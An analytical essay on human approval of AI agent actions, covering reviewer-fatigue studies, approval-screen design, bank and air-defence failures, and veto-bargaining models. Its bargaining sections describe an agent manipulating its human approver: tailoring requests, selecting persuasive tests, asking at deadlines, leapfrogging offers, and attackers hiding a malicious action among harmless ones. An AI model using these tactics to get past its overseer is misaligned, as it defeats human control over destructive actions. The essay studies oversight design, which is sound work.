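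The safest filter sends the reviewer some actions but not all, because it lets dangerous actions through if it sends too few and exhausts her into letting them through if it sends too many. In Turan's simulation of 125 actions with a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% let 42% through. These rates are high because Turan chose hard cases. An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by burying one malicious action in a stream of harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine requests for review, 50 harmless requests gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack needed about 100 harmless requests before it began to work.

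Turan acknowledges that these results follow from assuming a reviewer who tires, and that nobody has fitted the curve to real people. Anthropic's test supports the decline but not the starting point, because Turan's reviewer is perfect when fresh and the testers began at 17%.

Suppose a company's agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous. A reviewer who sees all 1,000 and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones stops about 3. Suppose instead that a filter sends her only 50 requests, including 16 of the dangerous ones. If she catches 60% of those 16, she stops about 10, even though she never sees the other four.

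The 60% is an assumption, and the case for the filter depends on it. At 17%, the rate in Anthropic's test before people tired, she would stop about 3 of the 16, and the filter would only save her time. For the case to hold, people must review better when they have fewer requests or when each one comes with better information.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. A second group reviewed only ten actions, because a model had already approved eight that the task required, and blocked 53.9% of the seven. The shorter queue did not help, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire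 anyone. The stakes were also low, and some participants may have liked the unrequested actions. In the first group, 30 of 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do.

A third group in the same experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" while they were still fresh, but 81% of the time they chose "ask", which postponed the decision. This group blocked the least overreach of the three, mostly because they approved it when prompted.

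A company could also have the filter refuse all 50 requests. That would stop 16 dangerous actions instead of 10, but it would also block 34 harmless ones. If the reviewer has the final say, she approves most of the harmless actions but also about six dangerous ones. If a dangerous action could cost $500,000 and blocking a harmless one costs $1,000, the company is better off refusing everything. Anthropic takes this approach to commands that would send code or secrets to an outside destination. The classifier is designed never to approve them, so a user who wants to run one has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

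### What the prompt shows

A reviewer with plenty of time can still judge only what she is shown. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents that had misused their access to files, or could have. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let actions run without looking at them, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. The reports show how these failures happen but not how common they are, because people report what annoys or alarms them. A prompt asking to run a file called setup.py, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in that file.

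*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that approval prompts in commercial products typically show a raw command on a single line, the least informative arrangement in its survey.

Even an expert can't always tell what a command will do by reading it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a standard command for deleting old build files. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In one of the paper's two example projects it deletes temporary files, and in the other it deletes the source code and its entire history. An approver who sees only the command, whether a person or a classifier, has to give the same answer in both projects and will be wrong in one.

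Their solution is to run the command first, in a sealed environment with a snapshot to return to. The system records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which outside connections it attempted, and passes a short report to a second model. If that model approves, the system keeps the changes; otherwise it restores the snapshot. The researchers tested this on tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool with hidden destructive code. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with their system, against at least 35.3% with the six existing systems they compared. They built a harmless version of each task, and their system blocked 1.0% of those. (One of the six was Claude Code's auto mode, but they ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result does not measure Anthropic's product.) The method works only for effects that a snapshot can undo. The sealed environment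 has no network connection because a snapshot cannot undo actions such as sending an e-mail.

People also decide better when they can see the consequences. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a file and asked to send the file to the auditor. The recipient was allowed and the file name was unremarkable, so the request looked fine to anyone who did not know where the contents came from.

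The volunteers saw one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in a sentence or two | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

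Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than an engineer would see at work, which probably kept the volunteers alert. The better screens also took about twice as long to read as the plainest one. At 33 seconds each, 1,000 requests would take more than nine hours and 50 would take less than half an hour, so a company can use the better screen only if it asks for approval less often.

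Zhong and colleagues would remove most of the requests. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user reviews and commits them. The agent can inspect and undo its changes there. The system interrupts the user during the work only for sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a leak. The agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves in eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects. The changes in the other three looked consistent with the task, leaving the user to catch them.

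### Approvals and warnings at two banks

Banks have relied on second and third approvals for much longer than software companies have, and their mistakes show that extra approvals can add little when every approver misreads the same screen. On 11 August 2020 Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but also sent them almost $900 million of its own money.

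Citibank required one person to enter the payment, another to check it and a senior manager to give final approval. Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 ruling on the bank's attempt to recover the money describes what they saw. To pay the interest, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting it required entries in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", but all three people believed that the first was enough. The software warned that funds would leave the bank but did not give the amount, and the three were expecting some money to leave. Furman ruled that lenders who had refused to return about $500 million could keep it, but an appeals court reversed him in 2022.

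A warning can also contain too much. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the number into the wrong field, which created a basket worth $444 billion. According to 2024 notices from two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had seen a pop-up containing 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss all 711 without scrolling down.

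The regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total and criticised it for having no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. The pop-up was also a weak check, because the person who had to confirm the order was the one who had made the mistake.

In both cases the screen was confusing but genuine. In February 2025, by contrast, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by tampering with its signing software, so that the people approving what looked like a routine transfer were signing over control of the wallet.

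### Seconds to decide

The people in these cases could have taken longer to decide, but the crew of an air-defence battery often can't, because they may be facing a missile that will arrive whether or not they have decided. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because of the way it was flying. The aircraft's identification equipment did not respond, probably because of a fault. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms, and some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they had little idea of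 what else was in the sky. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew followed the rules they had and believed they were defending themselves.

The Patriot operators had seen a conclusion on the screen but little they could use to question it. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and called its operation largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks its designers had in mind. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the enemy launched nine ballistic missiles at defended areas, so friendly flights outnumbered missiles by more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a very low false alarm rate will produce more false alarms than there are real attacks.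 The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the displays and training as well as the software.

A default setting led to the second shootdown, of an American F/A-18 on 2 April. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that after the Tornado was shot down, the Army had put its launchers on standby to prevent accidental firings. When a missile seemed to be approaching, a commander ordered a battery to ready its launchers. The order was meant to prepare for a decision, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready, so the order had the effect of an approval.

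Commanders can also create time pressure that the threat does not impose. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender. They said that early in the war in Gaza it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army treated its output almost as an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. According to the officers, the main check was that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. This check can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian marked because he has a name similar to a militant's or uses a militant's old phone.

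The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the conditions in international law and military directives. Both sides agree that a person had to approve each target, but they describe very different reviews.

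Later reporting supports the officers' account of pressure to work fast. In December 2024 the New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that the military used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and turned to an unproven system that relied heavily on AI to find more. It also reported that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack of 7 October 2023 but said that its forces had followed the law. The 20-second figure still rests on anonymous testimony.

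## How a veto holder's own interests change the outcome

The engineer can still decide badly for the company even if the agent cannot get around her refusal and her screen shows what a deletion would do and how likely it is to go wrong. This is because she weighs her own gain against her own loss, and that balance may differ from the company's.

### The approval threshold

Suppose an approved deletion brings a gain of *V* if it turns out well and a loss of *D* if it turns out badly, while a refusal changes nothing. If the chance of harm is *p*, approving is worth (1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *D* on average. That is positive when

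*p* < *V* / (*V* + *D*).

Suppose the company gains 1 from a good deletion and loses 99 from a bad one. It should approve a deletion whenever the chance of harm is below 1%. An engineer who personally gains 1 from a good deletion and loses 4 from a bad one will approve whenever that chance is below 20%, while one who gains 0.01 and loses 9.99 will refuse whenever it is above 0.1%.

A request with a 10% chance of harm would lose the company 9 on average, but the first engineer approves it because it is worth 0.5 to her. A request with a 0.5% chance of harm is worth about 0.5 to the company, but the second engineer refuses it because she would lose 0.04 on average. The first engineer is lax and the second is obstructive because neither weighs harm against benefit as the company does. The harm from a bad deletion is 99 times the benefit of a good one for the company, 4 times for the first engineer,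 and 999 times for the second.

The engineer's threshold depends only on the ratio of her gains to her losses, so the company doesn't have to make her bear its whole loss. If she received 1% of its gains and paid 1% of its losses, her threshold would be exactly 1%. This is hard to arrange, because the company can easily pay her a bonus for saved storage but can do little more than fire her for a bad deletion. She approves everything if she loses nothing from bad deletions, and refuses anything with the slightest risk if good ones bring her no benefit.

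In this example, better information can resolve the disagreement without changing anyone's motives. The company and both engineers would approve a deletion that was certain to be harmless and refuse one that was certain to do damage. The first engineer disagrees with the company only on requests with a chance of harm between 1% and 20%, and the second only on those between 0.1% and 1%. A test that moves requests out of those ranges removes the conflict. But this works only if the deletions that hurt the company also hurt the engineer. If her bonus rises with every deletion, including the ones the company regrets, a better test will not change her decision.

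### When the agent chooses the proposal

The threshold is set as if requests would take the same form whoever judged them, but an agent that can predict what the engineer will accept can shape its request to suit her. The standard model of this situation comes from local school budgets. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) considers an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that residents can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law usually sets. Only the official can put a budget on the ballot, an advantage called agenda power, so the voters cannot hold out for the budget they would like best.

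To apply the model to the database, let the outcome be the share of customer records that the agent deletes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of them). The status quo is 0. The company has told the agent to free as much storage as possible, so the agent aims for 1, just as Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent wants the largest budget he can get. The engineer wants some share *v*. Each party's loss grows with the distance between the outcome and its target, and overshooting is as bad as undershooting. The agent knows *v* and makes one request, which it cannot carry out without the engineer's approval. She can approve or refuse the request but cannot edit it.

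If she refuses, the outcome is 0, which is a distance of *v* from what she wants. She therefore accepts any request from 0 to 2*v*, because none of these is further than *v* from what she wants. (At exactly 2*v* she is indifferent and, by assumption, accepts.) The agent asks for the largest share she will accept, which is the smaller of 2*v* and 1.

Now suppose the company wants to delete 40% of the records, because they belong to customers who left long ago. The result depends on the engineer as follows:

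| Share the engineer wants deleted | Share the agent deletes | Distance from the company's 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0.6 |

An engineer who wants exactly what the company wants, which is to delete 40% of the records, lets the agent delete 80%. The company would do equally well with an engineer who refused every request, because 80% and zero are equally far from 40%. If the engineer wants to delete 50%, the company might as well have no gate. The company gets exactly what it wants if the engineer wants to delete only half as much as it does, or 20%.

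### Why a more cautious engineer can do better

The engineer who shares the company's aims is at a disadvantage because the agent can expect her to approve any request that serves the company better than a refusal. If it asks for 0.7, she will approve, because 0.7 is closer to the company's ideal of 0.4 than 0 is, and a refusal leaves the company at 0. She could threaten to refuse anything above 0.4, but the agent can predict that she won't carry out the threat, because doing so would hurt the company. The engineer who wants 0.2 really would refuse 0.5, so the agent does not ask for it.

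A rule can substitute for a cautious engineer. If the company forbids its engineers to approve more than 0.4 and they cannot waive the rule, the agent will ask for exactly 0.4 whenever the engineer on duty wants at least 0.2. But the company must then know the right limit in advance, and if it does, it could build that limit into the software and do without the engineer.

A company that can let the engineer edit requests, rather than only approve or reject them, should look for an engineer who shares its aims. That engineer will change 0.8 to 0.4 and approve the request, while the cautious one will change it to 0.2. The cautious engineer's advantage comes from being limited to yes or no.

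Where the restriction has to stay, a somewhat cautious engineer protects the company at little loss. If the agent turns out to aim for 0.4, as the company does, it asks for 0.4, and any engineer who wants at least 0.2 approves. An engineer who wants 0.2 therefore gives the company what it wants whether the agent aims for 0.4 or for 1. An engineer who wants 0.1 does not, because she refuses 0.4 in both cases.

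In this model the engineer never refuses anything, because the agent never asks for something she would refuse. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004), a survey of such models, concludes that how much power a veto gives can't be inferred from how often it is used. The engineer at 0.2 approves every request she sees, yet because of her the agent deletes 40% of the records instead of all of them. A log of her decisions would look the same as the log of an engineer who approves without reading. This is another reason the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is hard to interpret, although the agent had probably not tailored most of those requests to the person approving them.

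### What a refusal leaves in place

Agenda power also depends on the status quo. If a refusal leads to *s* instead of 0, and the engineer's preferred outcome *v* is greater than *s*, she accepts anything from *s* to 2*v* − *s*. Suppose a scheduled job deletes the oldest 20% of the records whatever she decides. The engineer who wants 0.4 now accepts no more than 0.6 instead of 0.8, which halves the company's distance from its goal. If the job deletes the right 40%, she accepts nothing beyond it.

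Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that most voters may be better off if the superintendent can impose some tax without asking them, because a "no" vote then no longer means having no schools. They called this conclusion "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". By the same reasoning, a company may protect its records by letting the agent delete a few of them without permission. The engineer can then refuse a larger request without leaving every obsolete record in place.

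A later change to Oregon's rules tested the idea. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its budget fell back to a level that was often zero or very low. Romer and Rosenthal describe a formula based on what the district had spent in 1916. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

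Proposers differ in how far they push. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied budget votes in 544 New York school districts for the 1975–76 school year. Large districts behaved more like the model's budget-maximizer, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. A company also should not assume that every agent will push as far as it can, because that depends on the agent's aims and how well it can predict the engineer's answer.

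In the school model the proposer cannot change the fallback, but a software agent sometimes can. Suppose the disk will fill up at midnight and stop the company's app. If the agent asks at noon to delete files, the engineer can refuse and look for another solution. If it asks at five minutes to midnight, refusing would cause an outage, so she will approve a much larger deletion than she would have at noon. An agent that asks only when a job becomes urgent will have this effect even if it didn't plan to. The company can restore her bargaining position by keeping spare storage that she can switch on when she refuses.

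### A menu when the agent is unsure

All these results assume that the agent knows what the engineer wants. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that this is the worst case for a veto holder, because the proposer asks for twice what the veto holder wants and leaves her no better off than if she had refused, unless she wants more than 0.5, when the limit of 1 on proposals leaves her with some benefit. So the engineer has a reason not to tell the agent exactly what she will accept. Keeping this secret may be difficult, because an agent that can read her past decisions can work it out.

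If the agent doesn't know *v*, a single request may be refused. Suppose *v* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent's loss is the square of the distance between the share deleted and 1. A calculation in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) implies that the agent's best single request is to delete two-thirds of the records. Engineers who want less than a third deleted will refuse. An engineer who wants 0.4 approves, which leaves the company 0.27 from its goal instead of 0.4. One who wants 0.2 refuses, and nothing is deleted.

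The engineer who shares the company's aims is now the better choice, and this holds well beyond these numbers. If the agent would make the same request to any engineer, the best engineer is one who would judge it as the company would. A more cautious engineer helps only when the agent expects that caution and asks for less as a result. In principle, a company would do best if its engineers shared its aims but had a reputation for being strict, at least until the agent learned the difference.

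The agent can also reduce the risk of a refusal by offering several options. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) works out which menu serves a proposer best when the veto holder can choose one item or reject them all. With *v* spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best menu contains every share from 0 to 1. The engineer picks the share she wants, so the one who agrees with the company deletes 40%. The agent also does better with this menu than with a single request. Its average loss is 0.33 instead of 0.41, because a third of engineers would refuse the single request and leave it with nothing.

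If the agent removes every option between 0.2 and 0.6 from the menu, engineers who want between 0.2 and 0.4 will choose 0.2, and those who want between 0.4 and 0.6 will choose 0.6. The agent loses from the first group and gains from the second. If the first group is at least as large as the second, an agent that dislikes risk should leave those options in.

If engineers who want large deletions are more common, the agent may do better with a shorter menu. When its loss is the distance from 1 and larger values of *v* are always more likely than smaller ones, it should offer only the deletion of all the records. In many intermediate cases, the best menu allows any deletion at or above a minimum. With a minimum of 0.6, the engineer who wants 0.4 chooses 0.6, and the one who wants 0.2 refuses.

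Kartik and colleagues find that, among menus with a minimum, the more likely the veto holder is to agree with the proposer, the fewer options she gets. Managers usually do the opposite and give more freedom to people who share their aims. The proposer offers options only to avoid a refusal, so it has less reason to offer them when it expects her to say yes. An engineer known to be easy-going may therefore see one large request where a stricter colleague would see several smaller ones.

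Middle options also matter in court. In *Beck v. Alabama* (1980), as Kartik and colleagues note, the US Supreme Court considered cases where the evidence clearly shows a serious violent crime but leaves doubt about whether it is a capital one. The court said a jury in such a case is more likely to convict when it should not if it cannot choose a lesser offence. An engineer who thinks some of the records should be deleted is in a similar position if she can only delete 80% of them or none.

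The company can require the approval screen to show a menu of options, even if the agent wouldn't volunteer one. But Kartik and colleagues point out that a veto holder may depend on the proposer for options because she lacks the time or expertise to find her own. If the agent offers to delete 80%, 90% or all of the records, the engineer has three options but no more protection than before. The company could require at least one option that removes only records whose deletion nobody disputes.

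### Asking again after a refusal

An engineer can't get a smaller request by refusing the first one if the agent knows what she wants. Cameron and McCarty describe a 2002 result by Primo, who showed that the proposer makes the same offer however many times it can ask. At the last request, the engineer who wants 0.4 will accept 0.8, because the only alternative is 0. The agent knows this, so it has no reason to ask for less at the request before that, and so on back to the first. Primo proved that the result also holds when there is no last request.

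When the agent is unsure of *v*, it learns something about *v* from a refusal, and the engineer can take advantage of that. She may turn down a request even though she prefers it to nothing, because she expects a better one. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) cites a veto message in which President Obama promised to sign the bill if Congress returned it with his concerns addressed. A blocked Claude Code agent that looks for a safer way to do the job is also making a revised proposal.

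The agent may start with a large request and reduce it after each refusal. Ali and colleagues show that if *v* could be anything from 0 to 1 and neither side minds waiting, the agent can lower its requests so quickly that the engineer ends up with roughly what she wants. The engineer who agrees with the company refuses until the request is close to 0.4. She gets about the same result as she would from the full menu, but answers many more requests.

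The agent can also start with a request that is too small, which Ali and colleagues call leapfrogging. Suppose it knows that the engineer wants either 0.4 or 0.6. If it starts high and works down, it will end at about 0.8. It cannot get an engineer who wants 0.6 to accept 1 first, because she prefers 0.8 and knows that the agent will offer it later. So the agent first asks for slightly less than 0.2. An engineer who wants 0.4 accepts, because she expects the next request to be for everything, which she would have to refuse. An engineer who wants 0.6 refuses because the request is too small. The agent then knows which engineer it faces, so it asks for 1 and does not lower its request. She accepts, because deleting everything is closer to 0.6 than deleting nothing.

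In this example, leapfrogging benefits the agent if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that the engineer wants 0.6. (If it is even more confident, it may request everything first and try the small request only after a refusal.) The result for the company depends on which engineer is on duty. If the engineer shares the company's aims, the agent deletes about 20% of the records instead of 80%, which is an improvement, but if the more permissive engineer is on duty, it deletes all of them.

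The agent can use this trick because an engineer may reject a deletion for being too small. A shop cannot, because a customer who is willing to pay a high price will also pay a low one. In practice the engineer might accept the small deletion and expect to approve another later, but this cannot happen in the model because bargaining ends with the first approval.

Ali and colleagues find that both patterns can be stable under some conditions, and that which one occurs depends on norms, meaning what the two sides expect of each other. A company therefore cannot use the theory to predict in general whether repeated requests will help it or the agent. In some cases the agent would be better off if it could ask only once.

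If voters rejected a school budget, Oregon's districts could hold a limited number of further votes. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal built a statistical model of those votes in *If at First You Don't Succeed* to estimate how much a district's superintendent learns about the voters. An agent could learn about its veto holder faster, since it may make more requests in a day than a school district holds votes in a decade.

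The bargaining models also assume that the engineer considers the tenth request as carefully as the first. Approval fatigue makes this unlikely, and an engineer who has refused an oversized deletion nine times may approve it the tenth time. The company could limit the agent to one request, but that request would again be a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If *v* is spread evenly, the engineer who agrees with the company would then approve deleting two-thirds of the records instead of about 40%. If she can set a limit when she refuses, and the agent must stay within it, she needs only one round to get what she wants.

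### Choosing what the engineer learns

So far the engineer has known which outcome she wants. More often she wants what is best for the company but isn't sure what that is, and she relies on the agent for information. Kim and colleagues studied a proposer that can choose which test to run before the veto holder decides. The veto holder sees the true result, so the proposer's only advantage is choosing the test.

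Let θ be the share of records the company should delete, which neither the agent nor the engineer knows. A negative θ means the company has deleted too many records and should restore some. If the engineer's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and θ, she accepts any request up to twice her average estimate of θ.

Suppose θ is equally likely to be anything from −0.8 to 1. Its average is 0.1, so without a test the engineer accepts the deletion of at most 20% of the records. The agent can do better with a test that shows only whether θ is above −1/3. The answer is yes 74% of the time. After a yes, the average estimate of θ rises to 1/3, and she accepts deleting two-thirds of the records. After a no, she refuses any deletion. If the agent's loss is the square of its distance from 1, the test reduces the average loss from 0.64 to 0.34. Kim and colleagues prove that no other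 test would reduce the agent's average loss further.

On an approval screen, the result might read "No customer has opened these records in the past month." This may be true and relevant, but a month without use is an easy standard to meet. If the engineer knew θ exactly, she would refuse half of the deletions she approves after a yes. In a quarter of them, the company should not have deleted the records.

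The company gains nothing on average from this test, even though the engineer shares its aims and makes the best decision she can. The agent has asked for the most she will accept after the test returns a yes, so the benefit of the good deletions only offsets the harm from the bad ones, and approving is worth exactly as much to her as refusing.

An agent may also do best by running no test. If θ cannot be negative, a risk-averse agent gains nothing from giving the engineer more information, because the size of the approved deletion would vary without being larger on average. An agent may therefore be as strategic when it offers little evidence as when it presents a persuasive test result. According to Kim and colleagues, persuasion helps the proposer most when the two sides start far apart, so the engineer should expect the most carefully chosen evidence when she has the most reason to object.

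These results hold only if the agent commits to a test and reports the result truthfully. If the agent already knows θ and merely tells the engineer that the records are safe to delete, she should ignore the claim, because in the model the agent would say the same thing whatever θ was. Real agents may also give reasons she can check, and those could be worth reading.

The obvious remedy is for the company to choose the test, but the outcome also depends on who sees the result first. Suppose the company's test reveals θ exactly, and the agent sees the result before it makes its request. The agent can then use the result to work out how much it can get. If θ is 0.3, it asks for 0.6, which leaves the company no better off than a refusal would.

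If instead only the engineer sees the result, the agent has to choose its request without knowing θ. In the same example, it again asks for two-thirds of the records, but the engineer now approves only when θ is at least 1/3, which happens 37% of the time instead of 74%. She no longer gives exactly those approvals she would have regretted. A company can approximate this arrangement by making the agent submit an exact request first, then running it on a sealed copy of the database and showing the result only to the engineer.

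## Veto holders who gain by approving

If only the engineer sees the test result, the agent cannot exploit it, but the company still depends on her to refuse when the result is bad. She may have a reason to approve anyway. Her bonus may grow with every completed clean-up, so that she shares the agent's reward. She may depend on the party she is checking, like an auditor who hopes the same firm will hire him next year. Or she may lose something if the action is delayed, while someone else bears the harm if it goes wrong.

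All of these raise her approval threshold. The engineer who gains 1 from a good deletion and loses 4 from a bad one has a threshold of 20%. If she also loses 1 in complaints and missed deadlines each time she refuses, her threshold rises to 40%.

### When a side payment is worth making

The crudest way to share a reward is a bribe. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published in a journal in 1986) analysed collusion in an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent knows how easy his job is and the principal does not, so the principal overpays him when it is easy. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy, which she can hide but not forge. If she reports it, the agent loses his extra pay, so he can offer her a share of that pay to keep quiet.

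In the database case, suppose an outside contractor runs the agent and earns $10,000 if the deletion goes ahead. The engineer finds proof that customers still use the records. The contractor would pay up to $10,000 for her approval, but a secret payment is usually worth less to her than it costs him, because he may have to disguise it as a favour and she has to worry about getting caught. If each dollar he spends is worth 60 cents to her, his best offer is worth $6,000 to her. The company can prevent the deal by paying her at least $6,000 whenever she produces such proof.

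More generally, let *G* be what the agent gains from a false approval, *k* the share of a side payment's value that reaches the veto holder, and *R* the reward that the principal pays her for proving there is a problem. A side payment is worth making when

*k* × *G* > *R*,

so the principal has to set *R* at *k* × *G* or higher. If one request in 200 is bad and the engineer catches 80% of those, a reward of $6,000 costs the company an average of $24 per request. That is cheap if a bad deletion costs $500,000. If a bad deletion costs only $5,000, the company would be spending $6,000 to avoid it, and should reduce the contractor's stake instead. With a fee of $2,000, a reward of $1,200 is enough, though the contractor then has less reason to carry out the deletions that the company wants.

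A company can pay its supervisors enough that they refuse bribes, but it then bears the cost of the extra pay. Tirole concluded that such collusion may considerably reduce both supervisors' effort and the communication within a hierarchy.

The reward is safe only because the engineer can't forge proof. If she could, she might collect $6,000 for refusing a harmless deletion, or ask the contractor for money to approve it. Often she has only a judgment that she can't prove either way. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort study such a supervisor in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*. If the supervisor didn't mind risk, the principal could let her keep the profit and bear the loss from her decisions. Few engineers could bear a $500,000 loss, so the company has to insure the engineer against most of it, which weakens her reason to be careful. In their model, the friction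 *k* depends on how much is at stake, how accurate the supervisor's information is and how much she dislikes risk, instead of being a fixed number.

The contractor could also pay the engineer earlier, so that she never looks for proof. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore it when supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. An engineer who expects $6,000 for each proof has a good reason to spend ten minutes looking for one, but less reason to spend a week on a search that usually finds nothing.

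### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

A party may not need to bribe the veto holder who checks it if it can give her more work. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. Strictly, the auditors had no veto, because the factory kept running while they wrote their reports. But a clean report let the factory carry on undisturbed, and a bad one could lead the regulator to cut off its electricity, so an auditor's temptation was much like the engineer's.

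Under the rules, an audit firm could lose its certificate for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that turned out to be subject to the audit rule. They assigned 233 plants at random to the new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

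- *Assignment*: the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- *Source of pay*: auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Plants under the old system reported paying about $480 on average.
- *Back-checks*: engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
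- *Pay for accuracy*: in the second year only, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, which let them compare auditors' reports with actual emissions. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings, compared with 19% of the back-checks, fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that shows compliance without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

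Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, but they were still not fully honest. For particulates, 39% of their readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-check readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The reform therefore probably did more than attract better auditors. The result also suggests that a company would gain more by changing what its current engineers stand to lose than by searching for unusually honest ones.

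About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the idea that an honest report changed a plant's behaviour when the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, and in fewer than 10% where the excess was under half the limit.

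The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping those readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers think the readings were genuine, because the same plants had been over the limit before.

The experiment does not show which of the four changes caused the effects, because plants in the new system got all four together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. There is some evidence on accuracy pay, because it started a year after the rest. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling as plants cleaned up, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. The researchers treat this as suggestive, since something else could have changed at the same time.

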